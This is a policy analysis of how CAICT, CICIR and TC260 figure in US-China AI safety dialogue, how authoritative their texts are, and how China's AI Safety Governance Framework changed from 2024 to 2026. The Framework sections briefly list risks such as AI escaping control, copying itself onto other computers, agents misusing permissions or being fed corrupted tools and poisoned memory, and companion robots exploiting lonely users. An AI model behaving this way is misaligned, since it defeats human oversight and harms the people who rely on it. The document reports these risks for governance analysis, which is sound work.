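# Chinese State Think Tanks and Standards Bodies in International AI Safety Dialogue

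## The three bodies and how semi-official dialogue works

AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, including accidents, misuse and loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop it. Foreign governments and researchers who want to discuss these risks with China meet officials, university scientists and, very often, staff of semi-official bodies, which belong to the state but cannot commit it in talks. The three that matter most for AI are the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) and the national cybersecurity standards committee, known as TC260.

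Foreigners talk to such bodies partly because of how the Chinese system distributes power and contacts. Matt Sheehan writes in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a 2026 guide to the Chinese AI bureaucracy, that the people best placed to engage with Americans often hold little real power, while those who hold it often have neither the experience nor the inclination to engage abroad.

### Tracks of diplomacy

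Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP), a conflict-resolution body founded by Congress, gives the usual definitions. Track I talks are between governments and are the only ones that carry official weight. Track 1.5 talks bring together officials, who attend in an unofficial capacity, and experts from outside government. Track II talks have no government participants.

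The first official US-China dialogue on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024 according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024), was Track I. China's foreign ministry led its delegation. Sheehan lists the other Chinese participants as the science ministry, the state planning commission, the internet regulator, the industry ministry and the Communist Party's foreign affairs commission, and lists no think tanks. In a recent Track 1.5 meeting, held in Beijing on August 25, 2026, Chinese agencies, local authorities and think tanks met American participants including the Asia Society. The agenda included both AI and trade, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026). The standard Track II example is the dialogue on AI and national security that the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua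 University in Beijing have run for seven years.

The tracks are not sharply separated. *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* notes that participants range from people with no tie to official life, through non-officials very close to their governments, to officials "acting in their private capacity". A researcher at a Chinese ministry's institute falls somewhere in the middle. A meeting can therefore meet the definition of Track II even when much of the Chinese side works for the state.

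One reason governments leave some of this dialogue to people who cannot sign agreements is deniability. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the Brookings-Tsinghua talks, said on Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that Track II lets participants explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability in the outcomes". A government can then adopt the ideas it likes and disown the rest. Another reason is that serving officials, Edelman said, have no time for 100-hour dialogues and 50-page studies. In Track 1.5 meetings, according to USIP, officials can also test a policy idea and refine it before it enters the formal process. Unofficial talks occasionally become official. Those behind the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization began as Track II and finished as Track I.

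The third reason is continuity, as the record on AI shows. Ryan Hass of Brookings called the 2024 official meeting "shambolic", because the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda. According to the newsletter aisafetychina, the governments then held no formal discussion of AI risks for two years, until their leaders agreed in May 2026 to resume. They did agree later in 2024 on keeping human control over nuclear weapons. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue continued during those two years. Unofficial channels can also be interrupted. Reuters' *US and China hold first informal nuclear talks in 5 years* (2024), carried by The Express Tribune, describes a Track II nuclear dialogue that met again in March 2024 while the official nuclear talks were stalled. The dialogue had stopped in 2019, when the Trump administration withdrew its funding.

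Edelman concedes that Track II can never claim more access than Track I. USIP advises that unofficial talks succeed most often when they have some connection to formal policy, so that participants take what they learn back to policymakers. A Chinese institute that writes reports for a ministry already has that connection, which is the main appeal of semi-official bodies as partners but also the main reason to wonder how freely their staff can speak.

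### Party, state and ministry institutes

In China, the Communist Party and the state are two hierarchies that share people and offices. According to Sheehan, the Party holds real political power and exercises it through direct reporting lines or through Party committees inside state organs. Some organisations are both Party and state bodies. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), for example, regulates the internet and also serves as the office of a Party commission chaired by Cai Qi, the chief of staff of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

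The CAC takes the lead in writing and enforcing China's binding AI rules, which cover recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the labelling of AI-made content. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees industrial uses of AI, co-signs the CAC's AI regulations and does much of the technical work behind them. The Ministry of State Security (MSS) is the civilian intelligence service. *Counter-Espionage and State Security* (Greitens 2025) describes its work as counter-intelligence, foreign intelligence and some domestic surveillance. Sheehan adds that it has a role in testing for cyber vulnerabilities.

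Chinese ministries do much of their work through institutes "directly under" them. These institutes have their own staff, directors and names, and often earn fees from outside clients, but the ministry supervises them and gives them tasks. They can advise on regulations and may even draft them, but they cannot issue them.

**CAICT** is an institute of this kind, under MIIT. It does research, runs tests and helps write standards. According to New America's *Profile* (2018), it has published white papers on big data, blockchain, cybersecurity and AI, served as a technical certifier in China's 5G trials, contributed to the Cybersecurity Law, and held seats on TC260's working groups. New America also read the white papers as an attempt by MIIT to gain influence in fields where several parts of the party-state were competing for it, so a CAICT text that appears to state a settled Chinese view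 may not do so. CAICT also belongs to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a group of existing institutes that China launched in 2025 as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. A foreigner is likely to meet CAICT staff at an industry conference or a standards meeting, and would seek them out to learn how Chinese organisations test AI models in practice.

**CICIR** is a foreign policy and security think tank in Beijing. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) describes it as a top think tank under the MSS with significant influence on leadership thinking about foreign policy. Its largest subject is the United States. A US government study, the Open Source Center's *Profile of MSS-Affiliated PRC Foreign Policy Think Tank CICIR* (2011), counted 380 staff, 150 of them research fellows or associate research fellows. It also found that 53 percent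 of the non-domestic articles in CICIR's main Chinese journal over a year and a half concerned the United States. CICIR publishes journals and books, submits research to government departments, trains graduate students and regularly receives foreign ambassadors and scholars. Visitors go there to hear how Chinese security specialists see a problem, and what the visitors say may go into a report to the government.

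**TC260** (National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity) is a committee without a research staff comparable to those of the other two bodies. Experts from companies, universities and institutes, including CAICT, do its drafting in working groups. It is formally under the Standardization Administration of China, though Sheehan counts it among the organisations under the CAC. It produces national standards and also technical documents, which rank lower and have no binding force of their own. Its best-known text abroad is the AI Safety Governance Framework (the Framework), a catalogue of AI risks and responses issued in September 2024 and revised in September 2025 and September 2026. Foreigners have reason to meet TC260's experts because they write the specifications against which Chinese developers will test their models. Foreigners may not realise they have met one, since these experts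 usually work for other organisations and introduce themselves by those affiliations.

### One word for safety and security

English separates safety, which is usually about accidents and unintended harm, from security, which is about attackers and hostile states. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both. The sentence *Rengong zhineng anquan xuyao guoji hezuo* can be correctly translated as either "AI safety requires international cooperation" or "AI security requires international cooperation". An engineer who worries about loss of control would welcome the first, while the second could be a proposal about hackers or terrorists.

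Translators choose between "safety" and "security" by context. New America's profile of CAICT refers to white papers on "AI safety" and "Big Data Security". In the Chinese name of the Ministry of State Security, *Guojia anquanbu*, the same word can only mean security. Sheehan uses both, writing of TC260's new "AI Safety/Security Working Group". Participants in the talks know that vocabulary is a problem. *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), a podcast from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), gave a segment to the importance of shared terminology. An English title with "safety" in it is therefore weak evidence that the Chinese authors meant what a Western safety researcher means by the word.

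### What "authority" can mean

A foreign reader who asks whether a Chinese text is authoritative may be asking any of three questions. Does it commit the government, so that another state could hold Beijing to it? Does it bind companies, so that a developer who ignores it risks a penalty? Or does it indicate coming policy, so that a reader can better anticipate next year's rules?

A foreign ministry statement expresses the government's position but places no duty on AI developers, while a CAC regulation binds developers in China but makes no promise to the US government. The Framework by itself does neither. Yet Sheehan reports that the catalogue of risks in its second version is now the roadmap for batches of new technical standards, which makes it a good guide to the standards that are coming. Much of the disagreement abroad about whether such documents "matter" arises because some people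 are asking whether a document states the government's position, others whether it binds developers, and others whether it helps predict future standards.

### How analysts rank Chinese statements

Analysts of Chinese politics have an older method for answering the first question. In 2012 Michael Swaine, in *Chinese Leadership and Elite Responses to the U.S. Pacific Pivot*, sorted Chinese reactions to a change in US policy into three ranks. *Authoritative* sources, which explicitly speak for the regime, are statements by the foreign and defence ministries, remarks by senior officials, and editorials in the Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*. *Quasi-authoritative* sources convey the view of an important organisation indirectly. His main example was a *People's Daily* column under the pen name Zhong Sheng, which sounds like "voice of the centre". Everything else, including signed articles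 by scholars, is *non-authoritative*. Swaine took from Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst of Chinese politics, the rule that the authority of an official comment depends on "the place of the issuer in the institutional hierarchy".

Godwin and Miller (2013), in *China's Forbearance Has Limits*, describe the levels within the top rank. A foreign ministry spokesman's remark at a routine press conference is the lowest. A formal "Ministry of Foreign Affairs statement" outranks it, and a "PRC Government statement" outranks both. Leaders' remarks also carry weight according to rank, so a provincial Party chief's count for less than a Politburo member's. Godwin and Miller warn that a leader's words need more caution when only foreign media have reported them, because Beijing has not vetted the wording or the translation. Remarks that reach the public through a foreign participant's notes of a closed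 meeting need at least as much caution.

Some have doubted the method, partly because Chinese media have changed so much, but Miller has since argued that its premises still hold. *Occidental Fall* (Czin and Matthias, February 2026) still uses the three ranks. The middle rank is the least stable. *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (The China Project, 2017) reports that Swaine later downgraded the Zhong Sheng column to, at best, a more prominent non-authoritative source. Recent studies also tend to call the middle rank "semi-authoritative", a term for texts, unlike "semi-official", which describes organisations.

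CICIR is the easiest of the three bodies to classify, because Swaine's *Chinese Views of U.S. Decline* (2021) has in effect done so. It cites a journal article by a CICIR vice president and newspaper articles by two CICIR researchers as non-authoritative sources, even though its notes identify the institute as an affiliate of the MSS. A signed article does not carry the parent ministry's authority. A report that CICIR issued in its own name might deserve somewhat more weight, but it would still not be an authoritative statement of the regime's views.

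CAICT and TC260 fit the ladder less well, since Godwin and Miller designed it to detect threats of military force, and neither they nor Swaine had standards committees in mind. Miller's rule still applies, however. A CAICT white paper carries the name of an institute one level below a ministry, and New America found that articles by CAICT's leaders give the MIIT view of a technology. The white paper therefore belongs near the top of the non-authoritative rank, and a CAICT expert's remarks at a dialogue belong lower in it. The Framework fits the middle rank better than these do, because a national committee issued it as an institution, in a field where the CAC holds regulatory power. None of the three bodies reaches the top rank. These rankings are provisional and could change with evidence about who approves each text.

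Low-ranked sources can still be informative. CNA's *Views from the Peoples Republic of China on US China Relations* examines 67 articles from 2021 by Chinese experts, including researchers at government-affiliated think tanks. It warns readers not to take the experts' views as official policy but still treats them as indicative. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss told The China Project that non-authoritative media show "the bounds of acceptable policy debate in China". The ranking was also not meant to measure legal force. An obscure technical standard is not on Swaine's list, but if a CAC regulation requires companies to meet it, it will change what they do more than most foreign ministry statements on AI.

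## Organisational records: who each body answers to

Under Miller's rule, the weight of a Chinese text depends on its issuer's place in the hierarchy, so readers need to know where CAICT, TC260 and CICIR sit to apply it. The evidence comes mostly from appointment notices, committee rosters, the bodies' descriptions of themselves, and profiles by outsiders. It is nearly complete for CAICT. TC260 formally answers to one superior but in practice to another. Chinese media hardly ever mention CICIR's most important tie.

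### CAICT

CAICT is open about being owned by MIIT. The website of GSA, an association of mobile equipment suppliers, describes it as a research institute "directly under" the ministry, founded in 1957. The institute started with telephone networks and took up AI only recently. It used to be called the Chinese Academy of Telecommunications Research, a name that people in the industry still sometimes used in 2018, according to DigiChina's *Knowledge Base*, a collection of reference articles on Chinese technology policy.

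The same description calls CAICT both "a specialized think-tank for the government" and a "platform for the industry". Its experts contributed to the Cybersecurity Law, which provides for security reviews of network products and services, and according to DigiChina, CAICT is one of the outside technical bodies certified to take part in them. It helps MIIT oversee industry alliances, such as one for the industrial internet, and has its own research centre on internet law. According to the Car Connectivity Consortium's *China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT)*, it also has a testing and certification business under the brand China Telecommunication Technology Labs.

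China's 5G trials show how promoting a technology and certifying it can overlap. MIIT, the state planning commission and the science ministry set up a group to promote 5G. The government then ran trials to certify that equipment met technical standards, and finished the third phase in mid-2018. CAICT, which belongs to MIIT, was a certifier in those trials.

A firm may deal with CAICT staff as drafters of a standard, examiners of its product, organisers of its industry alliance and advisers to its regulator. These roles create conflicts of interest. CAICT has a reason to favour standards that require the kind of testing it offers and to be lenient with its customers, and firms have a reason not to criticise it. The arrangement also has a practical benefit, because people who run tests know which requirements a laboratory can measure. Organisational records can establish that the roles conflict,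 but not whether CAICT has ever distorted a standard to sell tests.

The mixture makes it harder for a foreign partner to tell where a proposal comes from. If CAICT suggests joint work on testing AI models, the idea may come from MIIT, the institute's researchers or its commercial side. Because the CAC, not MIIT, leads on binding AI rules, a CAICT expert who describes a coming regulation is usually describing another agency's plans. The expert may be well informed but has no say over the final text.

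### TC260

TC260, formally SAC/TC260, is a technical committee of the Standardization Administration of China (SAC). SESEC (2024), a project co-financed by the European Commission that keeps a European standards expert in China, names the CAC, the SAC and MIIT as the bodies that lead TC260. Records of who runs the committee and who assigns its work help show which of the three matters most.

TC260's chairman, Wang Jingtao, comes from the CAC. In October 2023 China's State Council announced that he had become deputy director of the CAC and had left his post as deputy head of the agency that protects state secrets. By December 2024 he was also chairman of TC260, and in that role he gave the keynote speech at its twice-yearly "Standards Week", held in Haikou and attended by more than 900 experts from over 300 organisations. He told them to speed up standards for critical infrastructure, data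 and AI, and to use standards to increase China's international influence in cybersecurity.

SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026) identifies TC260's secretariat as the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), which is an MIIT institute like CAICT. A secretariat publishes drafts and collects comments on them, which gives its staff influence over wording and timing, though it does not choose the committee's political priorities. Institutes of both MIIT and the CAC hosted TC260's meeting in Kunming in September 2025. SESEC's *SAC/TC260 2nd Standardization Week 2025 Held in Kunming* (2025) lists the hosts as CESI, the city's cyberspace commission and the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which is the CAC's think tank.

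Much of the committee's agenda also starts at the CAC. In November 2025 the CAC published draft rules for security labels on internet-connected products and picked consumer cameras as the first category. In March 2026 TC260's secretariat issued a draft guide for testing the cameras, and within weeks a TC260 working group was discussing a national standard based on it. The CAC itself proposed a mandatory standard on the security of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by using other software. China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms operator, is leading the drafting.

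### Why formal and real control differ

The SAC has real authority over TC260, which can produce national standards only because it belongs to the national standards system that the SAC administers. TC260 approved 44 standards projects under the SAC's guidance in November 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted National Cybersecurity Standardization Technical Committee 44 national cybersecurity standards* (2024).

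The SAC oversees standards on every subject but does not regulate the internet. The CAC does, and it knows which rules are coming, needs technical specifications to make them work, and can supply a chairman with the rank to get other organisations to cooperate. Because the chairman's main job is at the CAC, he has good reason to follow its priorities, even though the committee's designation begins with the SAC's initials.

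TC28, the information technology standards committee, follows the same pattern as TC260. It sits formally under the SAC, but its chairman comes from the agency that regulates the field. SESEC's *Composition Plan of the 5th National Technical Committee on Information Technology Standardization* (2026) lists Xiong Jijun of MIIT as chairman. Three of the five vice chairmen come from MIIT departments, one from a department of the Central Military Commission and one from the defence industry regulator.

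In Sheehan's chart of the AI bureaucracy, dashed lines stand for ties other than direct reporting. Some of them, he writes, are "on-paper (but not real) control" and others are the reverse. TC260 has something of both: the SAC is above it on paper, but the CAC steers it in practice. The evidence for this steering is indirect: who chairs the committee and where its projects come from. No outsider has seen a CAC official change a draft. A TC260 text could closely reflect the CAC's wishes, or it could be largely the work of engineers whom the CAC left alone because the subject was technical.

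### Companies and foreign members

The TC260 drafting group most relevant to AI safety is Working Group 9 on AI security, which the committee set up at its Zhuhai meeting in spring 2026. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, chairs it. SESEC reports that the group's 89 member organisations include units of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Dell, Siemens and Fujifilm. At its first meeting the group considered eight new proposals for 2026, five standards already in progress and two mandatory standards.

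The foreign companies take part through their businesses in China. For example, the member is Siemens (China), not its German parent company. Membership gives them a seat in a group that discusses standards early, when they are easiest to change, but it has not given them the leading positions. A Chinese laboratory director chairs the AI group, a CESI researcher chairs a new study group on international standards, and a Chinese state company leads the drafting on agents. Some stakeholders objected that the definition of an "intelligent agent" was unclear and that binding rules might come too early, though SESEC does not identify them. It is hard to judge from a membership list how much such objections count when the CAC has asked for a standard.

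Foreign experts can also attend as guests. More than 30, registered with two international standards committees, came to the Kunming meeting from countries including Germany, the United States, the United Kingdom and France. Both kinds of contact are mainly about technical standards and market access. A Microsoft employee in Working Group 9 is in a different position from an American scientist at a dialogue on AI risk, because the employee is there for a company that will have to comply with the result.

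### The 2024 change of name

TC260 appears under two names. When it adopted 16 standards in April 2024, Digital Policy Alert (2024) still called it the National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee. On September 9 it released the Framework as the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, the name used in SESEC's *China Releases AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024). The name therefore changed between those dates, at least in English, although SESEC's report on the Haikou meeting that December used the old name.

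The renamed committee is the same body and kept its number. The new name better fits its real superior, the CAC, because "cybersecurity" appears in the title of the Cybersecurity Law and describes the field that the CAC regulates. There is no sign that the committee gained powers along with the name. The Framework came from this existing committee rather than from a new body that China had created for AI.

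### CICIR's account of itself

CICIR presents itself as a research institution. According to the Open Source Center's summary, its website in 2011 listed projects for the government, joint research with foreign institutions, publishing and teaching. The site traced the institute's creation to 1980 and to a State Council directive calling for new institutions to study international affairs. It gave no details of a tie to the MSS.

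The date is misleading because CICIR already existed in 1980, when the authorities opened it to contact with foreigners. David Shambaugh, an American scholar of Chinese politics, wrote in *The China Quarterly* in 2002 that CICIR was China's oldest think tank on international relations and the only one that kept working through the Cultural Revolution, which ended in 1976.

### The evidence for the MSS tie

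The best single piece of evidence for CICIR's link to the MSS comes from *Liaowang*, a magazine of China's official Xinhua News Agency, which described CICIR as "subordinate" to the MSS in January 2009. The Open Source Center calls this a rare exception to the Chinese media's silence. A state-run magazine had no obvious motive to invent such a link and good reason to be careful about it.

The most detailed account is an article by Shambaugh, a specialist. He wrote that the MSS "pays most of [its] bills" but that CICIR was bureaucratically subordinate to the Party's foreign affairs leading group, which was also its principal customer. His label for CICIR, a "Soviet-style intelligence organ", is his interpretation of these factual claims. He also made the much stronger claim that CICIR's leaders all had long careers in the intelligence service, but the Open Source Center points out that he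 gave no details.

Hong Kong magazines went further, but their accounts differed. *Cheng Ming* claimed in the 1990s that CICIR was the Eighth Bureau of the MSS. *Chien Shao* said in 2006 that it had instead been the eighth bureau of an older Party intelligence department, and that its status changed when the MSS absorbed that department in 1983. Both said that CICIR did research and analysis for the ministry, which is some evidence that it did. The details are less reliable, because the Open Source Center warns that *Cheng Ming* tended to sensationalise and that *Chien Shao* had a similar style.

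The Open Source Center's profile is probably the most cited document for the MSS link, and its origin in a US intelligence office makes it sound more conclusive than it is. Aftergood (2011), in *Chinese Think Tank Profiled by DNI Open Source Center*, noted that the public could read it only because of an unauthorised disclosure, but it was unclassified. According to its first page, it rests exclusively on selected media, and its compilers had not coordinated it with other parts of the US government. Its evidence for the link comes largely from *Liaowang*, Shambaugh and the Hong Kong press, so the profile and Shambaugh's article are not fully independent confirmations.

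Press coverage made the profile sound even stronger. The Washington Times (2011) reported that a "CIA report" gave insight into a meeting in Beijing between Vice President Joe Biden and five Chinese experts. It described one of them, CICIR's president Cui Liru, as a longtime MSS officer working undercover. The profile's biography of Cui lists research posts, a period at China's mission to the United Nations and a year as a visiting scholar in New York State, but no post at the MSS. An undercover career would not appear in a public biography, so Cui may still have been an intelligence officer, but the biography is not evidence that he was.

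Careers that span both CICIR and the Ministry of State Security (MSS) are better evidence, because ministers are public figures. Geng Huichang was president of CICIR from 1990 to 1993 and Minister of State Security from 2007 to 2016. In 2011 the Open Source Center had identified no other senior MSS official who had worked at CICIR. *Personnel Changes at the PRC's Organs for Taiwan Intelligence Analysis*, published by the Global Taiwan Institute in 2023, lists Lu Zhongwei, another former CICIR president, as a deputy minister in 2011 and 2012.

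Yuan Peng's case is the most relevant to foreign dialogue because so many Americans knew him. He was a visiting scholar at the Atlantic Council and at Brookings, directed CICIR's American studies institute and became CICIR's president. He also sat on the board of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit working to reduce nuclear dangers. NTI's *Dr. Peng Yuan* introduces him as a research professor and doctoral adviser. In February 2023 a media report suggested he had become a vice minister of state security under the name Yuan Yikun. That August the Global Taiwan Institute still described the appointment as unverified. In December The New York Times' *Chinese Spy Agency Rising to Challenge the C.I.A* (2023) stated it as fact, based on Chinese documents and interviews with more than two dozen current and former American officials, most of them anonymous.

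Yuan's years at CICIR and his stays in Washington are documented. A major newspaper credibly reported his move to the ministry. The claim that he was already working for the ministry while at Brookings is an inference that none of these sources establishes. Even basic facts about such people can be uncertain. NTI gives Yuan's year of birth as 1963, while the Open Source Center, relying on a local Chinese newspaper, gives 1966.

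Two of the institute's presidents, and very probably a third, rose to the top of the MSS, which is easier to explain if the ministry already regarded the institute as part of its own system. Governments everywhere recruit from think tanks, and an intelligence service that wants expertise on the United States might well look to the institute that studies it most, but secret services seldom bring in outsiders at the level of vice minister.

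CICIR's handling of appointments points weakly in the same direction. Yang Mingjie, the current president, took over in mid-2023 without a public announcement, and outsiders learned of it from an undated page on the institute's website. The Global Taiwan Institute considers this normal for Chinese intelligence bodies. According to the Open Source Center, Yang previously worked on arms control and counter-terrorism. He also holds a master's degree from the University of International Relations in Beijing, which Shambaugh says Premier Zhou Enlai ordered to be set up in 1964 to train intelligence personnel. Nearly half of CICIR's senior leaders in 2011 had studied or taught there. A degree from the university suggests a link to intelligence work but doesn't show that the graduate was employed in it.

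Recent specialists mostly take CICIR's tie to the MSS for granted but describe it differently. Greitens calls CICIR "MSS-affiliated" and notes that it houses the leading institute for research on Xi Jinping's state security doctrine. Joske and Jeon (2025), in *Redesigning state security*, go further and describe CICIR as a bureau of the ministry that does intelligence analysis. The details are hard to confirm because, according to the same study, no official chart of the MSS has surfaced. Analysts have published at least six versions of its structure over two decades, but these contradict one another and don't give the sources needed to settle the differences.

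A Chinese state publication, academic research and career histories therefore provide good evidence of an institutional tie, though its exact form is uncertain. The claim that any particular CICIR researcher is an intelligence officer needs separate evidence about that person, and nobody has published any for most of the institute's staff.

### Who reads CICIR's work

The body that controls an institute may not be the one that reads its work. According to an opinion column in The Korea Times (2020), Chinese scholars compete fiercely to get policy reports past the Party's General Office, which vets papers before they reach the top leader, but CICIR has its own channel. The column also mentions a view that the institute belongs under the Party's foreign affairs group, then headed by Xi, rather than under the MSS alone. Shambaugh had described a similar arrangement 18 years earlier, in which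 one body paid for the institute and another used most of its work.

A newspaper column is weak evidence of how documents circulate within the Chinese leadership. But if the column is right, CICIR is less like an ordinary ministry institute than its place on an organisation chart suggests. Officials above the ministry that funds CICIR would read its researchers' work, and a foreigner's argument could reach those officials without going through the foreign ministry or the CAC.

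### Whether a speaker had instructions

Public records show reasonably well where a person works and trained, and Liu Chong is a typical case. Thomas, in *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks*, lists him as executive director of CICIR's Institute of International Security Studies and a council member of the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association. He joined CICIR in 2008 after two degrees at Tsinghua University and took his doctorate at the institute itself. He took part in the Track II nuclear talks in Shanghai in March 2024 and published his impressions in a Chinese magazine that September.

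In the article, Liu argues that a larger Chinese nuclear arsenal could make relations with the United States more stable, and he approvingly cites the foreign ministry's recent policy papers. He also writes, in the first person, that the two countries share an interest in preventing nuclear war. His superiors might have assigned him the argument. He might sincerely believe it after 16 years in an institution where most colleagues think the same way, or he might have private doubts and know what a Chinese magazine will print. The article would read much the same in each case, and his career record fits all three.

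The difficulty is at least as great with the other two bodies. A CAICT engineer may attend a workshop with a brief from MIIT or simply at the organisers' invitation. Zhou Bowen runs a laboratory and also chairs TC260's AI group, and a listener cannot tell from the roster which role he is speaking in on a given day. Evidence that delegates were instructed has to come from elsewhere, such as a participant's account of how the Chinese side prepared, or an unfamiliar phrase that several delegates start using in the same week.

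## The AI Safety Governance Framework from 2024 to 2026

Unlike a delegate's instructions, the Framework is public. TC260 issued it on September 9, 2024 and released new versions on September 15, 2025 and September 14, 2026, each during China's annual Cybersecurity Week. All three versions have the same structure: principles, a catalogue of risks, technical countermeasures, governance measures and practical guidance. Readers can therefore compare them passage by passage to see what the drafters added, moved or reworded as AI changed.

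### Version 1.0: two classes of risk

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) starts with a list of aims, including prioritizing innovation and safeguarding national sovereignty. It then sets out four principles, under which the authorities should leave room for innovation but act promptly on serious threats, revise their measures as risks evolve, combine technical controls with good management, and cooperate with other countries.

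The framework lists 13 inherent risks, which arise from the technology's models and algorithms, its data and the systems it runs on, and 13 application risks, which arise from how people use it. The inherent risks include hallucination, in which a model presents invented content as fact, and data poisoning, in which attackers tamper with training data. The application risks include leaks of business secrets, help for non-experts who want to make chemical weapons, and "cognitive warfare", the use of fake content and social media bots to shape what a population believes.

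A table at the end of the framework matches every risk with countermeasures. It lists five technical measures for improper or poisoned training data, including a rule that developers exclude sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It lists only one for AI that becomes uncontrollable, which is that systems in government, critical infrastructure and other fields that affect public safety should have efficient emergency controls. Such controls would help a hospital switch off a faulty diagnostic system but would do much less against an AI that had copied itself onto other computers.

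The framework gives practical guidance to four groups. Developers should test their models regularly and be able to return a commercial product to an earlier version. Service providers should report safety incidents to the authorities. Users in key sectors should keep AI under human authorisation and be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident. Ordinary users should choose reputable products and avoid entering sensitive information. More ambitiously, TC260 suggested that the authorities keep a register of AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacity passes a threshold, but it gave no figure for the threshold.

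### Version 2.0: derivative risks and grading

The 2025 version added a third class, derivative risks, which covers AI's wider effects on society and the environment. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* gives job losses, pressure on energy supplies and threats to education as examples. The drafters also became much blunter about jobs. In 2024 they wrote vaguely that AI would transform "traditional views on employment, fertility, and education", but a year later they predicted "a significant decline in demand for traditional labor". *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) singles out this prediction as a marked change.

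The 2024 framework only called on regulators to grade AI systems, while the revised version also explains how to grade risks. It sets five levels, from low to extremely serious, based on the setting in which a system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. A spelling checker would presumably rank near the bottom, and a highly autonomous system that helps run a national power grid near the top. Sheehan and Singer find the method "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic", and note that the drafters want each sector's regulators to adapt it.

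The guidance is now organized by stage of a system's life (development, deployment, operation and use) instead of by type of actor. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a commentary with a translation of the CAC's announcement, exaggerates the difference between the versions by describing 1.0 as a "declaration" and 2.0 as an "instruction manual". The commentary treats the 30-odd pieces of guidance in 2.0 as a sign of greater detail, but 1.0 already had 35. It presents the UN, APEC, the G20 and BRICS as new forums for cooperation, though the 2024 drafters had named all four. It also attributes three classes of risk to 1.0, which had two.

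The passages on weapons did change. In 2024 the drafters wrote that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Sheehan and Singer report that in 2025 the drafters described how terrorists might get this knowledge from a model that looks up documents while it composes an answer. They consider the passage perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that training a modern model inevitably takes in knowledge with military uses. One of the countermeasures they quote, keeping sensitive weapons data out of training, was already in version 1.0, but by itself it would not stop a model from looking the information up.

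The drafters also paid more attention to open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. They worried that these models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, and that a defect in one popular model would spread to every product built on it. This warning from a state committee is notable because Chinese companies release many open-source models and the government has generally supported them. Sheehan and Singer found the remedy unsatisfying because it amounted to advice to assess the spread of flaws more thoroughly.

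An appendix on trustworthy AI puts human control first. It calls for people to make the final decision at critical stages and for developers to provide "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations.

### Version 3.0: agents, robots and self-improvement

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps the three classes of risk and adds separate headings for agents and for embodied AI, which perceives and acts through a physical body such as a robot or a vehicle. An agent may misuse its permissions, misunderstand its task, use a tool that an attacker has corrupted, or have its memory altered or stolen. A robot may misread its surroundings, injure someone, or exploit a lonely person's attachment to it. When machines work as a group, one machine's failure can cause the others to fail.

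Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained the new headings in an interview published in English as China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). He said that people in the internet era projected real-world practices and information into cyberspace, while agents' online actions can also have consequences in the physical world. The framework has a separate appendix on managing agent risks, which fills nine of the roughly 48 pages of Chinese text, compared with three for grading and two for the trustworthy AI principles.

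Cyberattacks also have their own heading. The drafters argue that AI lets unskilled people carry out complex attacks by describing them in ordinary language, while defences that rely on fixed rules may fail. They add that uneven progress in AI upsets the balance of cybersecurity capabilities, probably referring to American companies' lead. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that the Minister of State Security, Chen Yixin, wrote the day before the release that Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI cybersecurity model could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure.

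The 2025 framework concentrated on open models, but the 2026 framework criticises closed ones as well. It says that the company that makes a closed model designs its safety mechanisms alone, and that outsiders can hardly audit them. It also says that users can remove the safety mechanisms from an open model, and that the developer cannot update every copy. Both criticisms are fair, though the criticism of closed models also suits China, whose leading developers publish their models.

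Two additions concern more extreme risks. In its preface, the Framework says that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend, in which models optimise themselves and recursively improve, and that people should watch whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed human foresight and control. Its general aims include actively studying shared norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. This aim commits nobody to more than study, sets no deadline and names no forum. A separate principle on cooperation names the World AI Cooperation Organization as a platform for aligning rules and standards.

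### Who drafted each version

The lead organisation changed from year to year, but all of them belong to the CAC's system. Geopolitechs reports that TC260 led the work on version 1.0 and gathered input from across the AI community. The National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team (CNCERT), which coordinates China's response to cyber incidents, organised the drafting of version 2.0, although the CAC's announcement described it as a TC260 technical document.

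TC260 itself organised the drafting of version 3.0. The official notice, carried on Xinhua's website (新华网, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026), names only two participants, the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology support centre. It describes the others only as professional bodies, research institutes and companies, which may include CNCERT.

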